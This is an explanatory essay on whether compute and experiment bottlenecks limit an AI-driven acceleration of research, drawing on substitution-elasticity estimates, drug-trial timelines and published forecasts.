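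To test whether a model can use its waiting time, Jaffe and Sherburn also made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began to write down predictions and to decide in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the range of uncertainty includes no gain. A researcher can also skip an experiment if they can predict its result well enough. In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

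These problems were unusually convenient because they could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component, although none of the human experts produced one either.

No simulation of the human body is good enough to replace a clinical trial. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better cell and animal models, which would reduce the number of attempts needed. But Jones notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not by itself sped up drug design very much so far.

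Running trials in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but doesn't shorten any of them. According to BIO, about 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. A company that tested 50 unrelated drugs at once would have a 98% chance of at least one success, but would still wait 10.5 years for it and would need 50 times as many patients. Researchers also couldn't use the result of one trial to plan the next. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of an intelligence explosion should include a limit on how much research can happen at once.

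Faster tools would shorten the wait for experimental results. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returns to his scenario of an AI that orders custom proteins to build such tools, and notes that some laboratories deliver within 72 hours. If the first design works, the AI has its tools in three days. If it needs 100 attempts, one after another, it waits ten months. The wait for the tools therefore depends much more on how many attempts the AI needs than on how fast it thinks.

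Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because 0.6% of these came late, from the breakdown of atoms that had already split, the reaction doubled only every two minutes. If the same multiplication had come from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI, though Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as proof of anything about it. An AI that improves itself by rewriting its software benefits almost at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait years for each round of improvement.

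### Whether more thought can replace computing

Computing for experiments is the scarce input in AI research, so the pace of progress depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for the shortage. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if σ is below 1, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips can speed up progress only to a limit.

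Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if both inputs start with equal weight, the maximum gain is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| σ | Maximum gain from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71, close to an estimate for US manufacturing | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

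In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering wages, staff numbers, computing and the price of renting chips. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing are good substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra computing.

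The two estimates use the same data, but the first counts raw computing and the second counts experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest models. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. The price of one near-largest experiment rose faster than wages because the biggest models grew so quickly. Companies still shifted their spending towards these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them.

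The data cannot show which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

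In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that the ceiling is probably high. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Over the past ten years, companies have also been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of their largest models, and progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time. Davidson also points out that the manufacturing estimates describe adding more workers, not smarter ones. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

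In the middle case, where σ equals 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion still requires r, the returns to research effort in Davidson and Houlden's model, to stay above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the number of published papers, and their central figures for three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and there were no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. But Ho and Whitfill also estimate that computing takes up about two thirds of research spending. If computing stays fixed while only the number of researchers grows, the effective r falls to a third, or about 0.4 to 0.6, and the acceleration dies out.

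By this last calculation, if computing counts for two thirds of research effort, ten times the computing should make progress 4.6 times faster, close to the fivefold gain the Gemini researcher expected. The researcher's figure is one person's guess, but it suggests that experiments already limit AI research a good deal.

Growth in computing power would relax the limit. Genewein and colleagues think the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, because effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. Using Epoch AI's index of AI ability, they calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the increase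 per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

### Evidence that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how many improvements they find. If researchers with a tenth of the computing did nearly as well, and their methods still worked on the largest models, experiments would be much less of a bottleneck than in the pessimistic estimate. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish what kinds of experiments they run and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AIs that do research.

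The pace of progress is also evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI multiplies this pace by 1.7, which fits every row of the table except the first. If AI made software improve ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, the manufacturing figure would be ruled out. If AI did nearly all the planning and programming but the pace stayed at two or three times the human rate, the sceptics would be right about AI research, the field where waiting for experiments should be easiest to avoid.

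In biology, Amodei's forecast would gain support if discoveries as important as CRISPR began to arrive ten times a year, or if most drugs that entered human trials succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if AI designed thousands of good drug candidates and patients still waited ten years for them. A rise in the number of promising candidates would prove little by itself, because finding candidates was never the slowest step.
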